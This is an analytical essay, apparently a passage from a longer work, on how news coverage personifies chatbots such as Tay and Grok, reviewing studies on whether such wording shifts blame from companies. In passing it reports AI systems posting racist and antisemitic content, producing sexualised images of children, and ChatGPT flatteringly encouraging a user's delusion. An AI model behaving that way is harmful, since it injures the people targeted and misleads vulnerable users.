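The newsletter The Present Age has since combined the two complaints. Its article *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* argues that writing about chatbots as if they were people shifts the blame for companies' decisions onto their products. Another of its articles, *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, gives an example. After Grok produced sexualised images of children, Reuters ran a headline that began "Grok says" and gave the bot's account of lapses in its safeguards. This took the place of an explanation from xAI, which had answered Reuters's request for comment only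 with an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies".

Reuters treated Grok as a witness to what xAI had done, which it couldn't be. That is a serious fault, but a different one from calling a bot racist, because a writer who insults a bot can still hold its owner responsible. Hall called Grok a "feral racist" and Musk's "robot child", and blamed Musk all the more, since people expect parents to answer for their children.

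## Whether such coverage changes what readers believe about machine learning

People who object to headlines like "Grok says" usually make three claims together:

1. News stories describe AI systems as if they were people.
2. Readers come to believe it.
3. Readers then blame the program, and the company behind it escapes.

Each claim could be true without the next. The first has good support. The second has some, mostly from studies that used descriptions much more elaborate than a headline. Experiments on the third have had conflicting results, partly because they measured blame in different ways.

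### How common human-like wording is

Researchers can measure such wording automatically. *AI as We Describe It* (2025), a study of how public discourse represents language models, uses a method that hides the AI's name in a sentence. A language model estimates the probability that a human pronoun such as "she" fills the gap, and the probability that a non-human one such as "it" does. The score is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, so it is positive when the human pronoun is likelier and zero when both are equally likely. "___ praised Hitler" would presumably score high and "Microsoft switched ___ off" low.

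*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) found human-like wording in 34 percent of research abstracts in January 2023 and 40 percent in December 2024. Since researchers use such wording themselves, journalists who write that a model "thinks" may have picked up the habit from the people who build it.

*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) collects examples from press coverage of a portrait that sold for $432,500 at Christie's in 2018. Reuters wrote of "art created by artificial intelligence", though a Parisian art collective had selected, printed and sold the picture. Christie's had also advertised the portrait as the work of an algorithm, much as Microsoft had advertised Tay as a bot that got smarter as people chatted with it. The examples are hand-picked, so they show that such wording occurs but not how often.

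A sentence can score high without being misleading. "Tay posted racist tweets" is true, but it would probably score as human-like because people post most tweets.

### What people tweeted about Tay

To study how people talked about Tay, Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016 under hashtags such as #taytweets. They read the tweets for recurring themes, then compared notes to catch each other's blind spots.

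Researchers found two themes in people's reactions to Tay. Some saw it as a victim, a naive creature that Twitter, millennials or humanity in general had corrupted. One wrote that it "just held up a mirror to what ppl think is engaging or funny". Others saw Tay as a threat and compared it to the machines in the Terminator films or to Ultron, the robot villain in Marvel's comics.

Neff and Nagy observe that the victim and threat themes differ over who is in control. Describing Tay as a victim implies that technology is neutral until people corrupt it, while describing it as a threat implies that people can no longer control technology. They find neither view satisfying and propose symbiotic agency instead.

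The idea builds on what the psychologist Albert Bandura called proxy agency, getting something done through somebody else, as a client does through a lawyer. Users act through a bot, and its abilities, real or imagined, in turn affect what they try to do with it. A troll needed Tay to make a Nazi slogan appear under Microsoft's name, and Tay's conversations depended on users taking part.

This is a reasonable explanation of why similar technology had such different results in China and on Twitter, but it doesn't settle who is to blame for them. The trolls and the company both contributed, and they could deserve very different amounts of blame.

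The study is weak evidence that people believed Tay had a mind. Someone who calls a chatbot "the new Ultron" is probably joking. Neff and Nagy also selected tweets that referred to Tay's actions and personality, which would tend to leave out people who thought of it as ordinary software. They don't report how many tweets fell under each theme.

The study cannot show that the press caused these reactions, because it has no comparison group of people who hadn't seen the coverage. Microsoft had already given Tay a name and a teenager's slang, and called it "she", which could have prompted the same reactions without the press. Decades earlier, people had confided in Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA even after he explained to them how it worked. The 2019 framing study found similar sympathy for Tay in news stories, but reporters read Twitter too, so the tweets could have influenced the stories.

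### Whether readers believe the description

To test how a description affects readers, researchers have to give different people different descriptions of the same system. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) did this in one of the eight studies in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. They analysed answers from 737 Americans who had read about a hiring algorithm that gave women low ratings. One group read that the algorithm was "just like a human being", with tastes and opinions of its own, and the other group read that it was a mathematical tool.

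The human-like description discussed the algorithm's inner life at greater length than any headline about Tay did. On a scale from 0 to 100, the description raised the algorithm's average rating for human-likeness from 20 to 40, and its rating for prejudice from 46 to 60. But people who read it still rated the algorithm below the midpoint for human-likeness, and gave it 67 for machine-likeness.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested wording closer to real journalism. They took excerpts from published articles about language models and recommendation systems, seven or eight pages on each, and edited them into one version that described AI in human terms and one that used plain language. Participants given the first version read that nobody understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while those given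 the second read that nobody understood "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers analysed responses from 718 Americans, who answered questions before and after reading one of the versions. The questions covered who is responsible when AI does harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it would replace doctors and teachers, whether safety tests work, and whether AI is good for society.

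The researchers compared the versions using Bayes factors, which show how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can support the conclusion that there is little or no effect. With both technologies combined, the Bayes factors supported that conclusion for 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive for the last. Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI, and their view of its effect on society became clearly more negative. So one reading session can change opinions, but a text's content seems to matter more than whether it uses words like "think".

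This is the best evidence so far on the effect of ordinary wording, and it counts against the stronger warnings about such wording. It doesn't rule out a small effect, or one that builds up over years of headlines. The passages were neutral explanations rather than reports of a scandal, and the survey included no question about whether an AI can be racist.

Most people seem sceptical about machine minds to begin with. *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans* (Wilson, Stefanik and Shank, 2022) found that people explaining a wrong in their own words were more likely to deny agency to an AI than to a human, and to describe it as programmed. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024), 180 people rated AIs in stories based on real incidents. On a scale from 1 to 7, the AIs averaged 2.5 for abilities such as awareness and planning, and 1.6 for having emotions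 or a personality.

### Whether it moves blame

Shank and DeSanti (2018), in *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations*, asked people to judge seven real events that had been in the news. The abstract's example is a beauty contest whose AI judge the media called "racist" after it chose mostly light-skinned winners. The abstract doesn't mention Tay, so it doesn't support citing the result as a finding about Tay.

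In one experiment, participants read about an AI that either had or had not done something wrong. Those who read about a violation attributed more wrongness to the AI, but not to the organisation, the programmer or the user. The experiment varied what the AI did, not how a journalist described it, so it does not show that press framing produces this pattern, which is the outcome critics of the press fear. Also, only 43.5 percent of those who read about a violation were sure that one had occurred.

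Joo varied the description of the AI. In one experiment, some of the 163 participants read about an AI that gave out Covid vaccines unfairly. Joo happened to name this AI Tay, and the human-like version was described as a tall man of 30 who enjoyed hiking and *Star Wars*. Participants rated each party's fault separately. Another experiment, with 101 participants, concerned an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old, and participants divided 100 percent of the responsibility among the parties.

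| How participants assigned blame | Party | Plain description | Human-like description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings, 1 to 7 | The AI | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| | The company | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Shares of 100 percent | The AI | 5.8 | 10.2 |
| | The company | 29.5 | 23.2 |

The AI got more blame in both experiments, but the company got less only when participants had to divide a fixed total, so any extra blame for the AI had to come from someone else. When participants could blame everyone as much as they liked, the company's rating rose slightly, though the rise could be chance. The evidence that the company's share fell is also weak, because the fall was significant only in a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in one direction. The usual two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.09, above the customary limit of 0.05.

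People may not think of blame as a fixed total to be divided, since anyone can be angry at a bot's users and its maker at once. The fixed-total model fits headlines better because they often have room to name only one culprit.

Epstein and colleagues found that describing AI as human-like can increase the blame on some people and reduce it for others. Their participants read about AI-made art that either sold at a prestigious auction or broke copyright law. In one version the AI was an artist's tool, and in the other it was an artist itself. Participants who read the second version assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the "technologist" who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. They also gave the technologist a larger share of the prize money or fine, and the artist a smaller one.

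This is hard to apply to Tay because Microsoft played both roles. It wrote the software, like the technologist, and used it to produce a trained system, like the artist. Based on the experiment, Microsoft would get more blame in one role and less in the other. Twitter's users most resemble the "crowd" whose work the algorithm learned from, and the responsibility assigned to the crowd hardly changed. Epstein and colleagues also point out that their two versions differed both in wording and in how independently the AI behaved, so either could have caused the shift.

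Bigman and colleagues mainly compared algorithms with people. In their central experiment, 770 participants read that either an algorithm or a human resources specialist had rated women lower than men. Outrage averaged 61 out of 100 for the algorithm and 73 for the human. Participants also saw less prejudice in the algorithm, which statistically accounted for the difference in outrage. A first round with 240 people had not produced a statistically significant result, so the researchers announced a larger sample and continued.

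In another of their studies, 225 men indicated how strongly they agreed that the company was legally liable for intentional discrimination. Their agreement averaged 49 out of 100 when an algorithm had done the rating and 67 when a person had. The lower figure for the algorithm isn't necessarily a mistake, since the question was about intent.

If people are calmer about algorithms because they see less prejudice in them, calling an algorithm sexist might make them angrier. Yet in the study with the human-like description, outrage was 52 out of 100 in both groups, even though one group saw more prejudice. Bigman and colleagues suggest that people's tendency to trust and forgive machines that seem human offset the effect of seeing more prejudice. That is plausible, but they didn't measure trust or forgiveness in that study.

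Information about the people behind the algorithm had a larger effect. Some participants read that it came from a software firm known for paying women less and treating them badly. Their outrage averaged 5.8 on a 7-point scale, the same as for a human who discriminated. When the firm had been founded by women and paid everyone equally, outrage averaged 5.0. This supports the critics' advice to write about companies, but not their theory that human-like wording protects those companies.

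Outside the laboratory, people do often blame the program. *Blame attribution in human-AI and human-only systems* (Franklin, Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 2023) examined 563 tweets that assigned responsibility for incidents such as self-driving car crashes and Amazon's biased hiring algorithm, along with some cases that involved no AI. The sample did not include Tay. Their writers blamed an algorithm 32 percent of the time, a company 13 percent and users 6 percent. Many people who tweet that an algorithm is biased may be using shorthand, as people do when they call a law racist, but few seem to have been thinking about how such systems learn, since only six tweets mentioned the data an AI had learned from.

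Hou and colleagues also had participants rank the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms. The wording of the articles made little or no difference to the rankings. This is less reassuring than their other results, because even the catastrophe articles hardly changed how participants ranked users and developers. Perhaps wording doesn't affect blame, or perhaps ranking three parties is too crude a measure to detect much.

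### What journalists should write

The Associated Press has advised journalists against describing AI in human terms, as have the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan in a list of common pitfalls. Luccioni and Marcus, in *Stop Treating AI Models Like People*, call the underlying mistake "overattribution" and cite a tweet by US senator Chris Murphy as an example. Lawmakers who think a chatbot has beliefs may regulate the wrong thing. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, written for the campaign group EPIC, argue that such language helps large technology companies control the debate about regulation.

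Parker Molloy made the complaint about chatbots "admitting" things in The Present Age in July 2025. ChatGPT had encouraged Jacob Irwin's delusion that he had found a way to travel faster than light. When his mother asked it to report what went wrong, it produced text that fit the request. The Wall Street Journal sent subscribers a notification describing this as a "stunning moment of self reflection" in which ChatGPT "admitted" its part. Molloy thought the Journal had given too little prominence to its best material, including a former OpenAI employee's statement that the company was trading safety off "against shipping new models".

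Molloy also rewrote an NBC News headline, "AI chatbot Grok issues apology for antisemitic posts", as "Musk's AI Company Apologizes After Chatbot Posts Hitler Praise". The new version is better whatever readers believe about machine minds, because xAI wrote the apology. Another suggestion, "OpenAI Knew Its AI Was Dangerous, Kept It Running Anyway", is riskier because OpenAI had acknowledged that a version of its model was too flattering, and "dangerous" is a stronger claim. An editor needs more proof to accuse a company than to accuse a bot, which may be one reason bots appear in so many headlines.

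The case against human-like wording is strongest when reporters use a chatbot as a source, as Reuters did with Grok over its sexualised images. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* reports that news outlets covering that scandal treated an apology by Grok as a company statement, when a user had asked Grok to write a "heartfelt apology". Those stories misattributed the apology, which can be shown without an experiment on readers.

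The word "racist" is easier to defend because it quickly tells readers what happened and roughly who was insulted. Molloy's model headline for an AI failure, "OpenAI's System Generates Harmful Content", names the company but doesn't specify the content, which could be a bomb recipe or a slur. Microsoft's first statement about Tay called some of its responses "inappropriate", which could have meant swearing. A reporter who avoids "racist" so as not to treat a program as a person may end up with wording that suits the company better. The category-mistake argument doesn't require avoiding the word, since it doesn't rule out the phrase "racist tweets". Scherer put "racist chatbot" in a title and still complained that the press made Tay sound like a "cute, innocent little chatbot" that Twitter had ruined.

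Molloy also recommends explaining how the system works, arguing that a sentence of clarification can prevent a lot of confusion. This is good advice for other reasons, but it may not make a program seem less like a person. In Shank and DeSanti's experiment, information about the algorithm increased the impression that the AI had a mind, though the effect was marginal.

Williams and Tobin-Miyaji include "learning" among the human actions that people wrongly attribute to AI. Reporters can hardly avoid the word when the field is called machine learning. But in Tay's case, "learned" and "taught" were probably more misleading than "racist". Anyone could read the tweets that were called racist, but nobody outside Microsoft has been able to confirm that users' messages changed the bot, as "taught" implies. None of these experiments tested what readers conclude from the word "taught".

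### The Tay story in four headlines

The same events could produce four quite different headlines, depending on the subject of the sentence.

| Subject | Headline | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tay | "Tay praises Hitler within a day of joining Twitter" | Who prompted it, who built it, and that it had no idea who Hitler was |
| The users | "Twitter users trick chatbot into posting racist tweets" | Microsoft's decision to publish whatever the bot produced, and the offensive tweets that nobody dictated |
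| Microsoft | "Microsoft releases chatbot that posts racist abuse" | The people who worked to get abuse out of it, and Microsoft's attempts to filter it |
| The learning method | "Learning from the public turns chatbot racist" | Everyone involved, and the doubt about whether Tay learned from the public at all |

The headline about Tay was the easiest to verify on 24 March because the tweets were available to read, but it sounds as if Tay were a person with opinions. The headline about users is accurate for the tweets that users dictated, but it is a guess about the rest. The headline about Microsoft is true however each tweet arose, though a hurried reader might think the company had wanted Tay to post such tweets.

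The headline about the learning method has the least evidence behind it, and readers would take the most doubtful lesson about machine learning from it, even though it sounds the most technical and contains no accusation.

A fifth headline, "Microsoft withdraws chatbot after users get it to post racist tweets", covers more of the story in eleven words. It still omits the tweets that users hadn't asked for, and it could be more specific about whom the tweets insulted. To find out whether the wording affects readers, researchers could put the five headlines above the same article. They should ask readers separately how much they blame Tay, the users and Microsoft, and whether they think Twitter had taught the bot anything.
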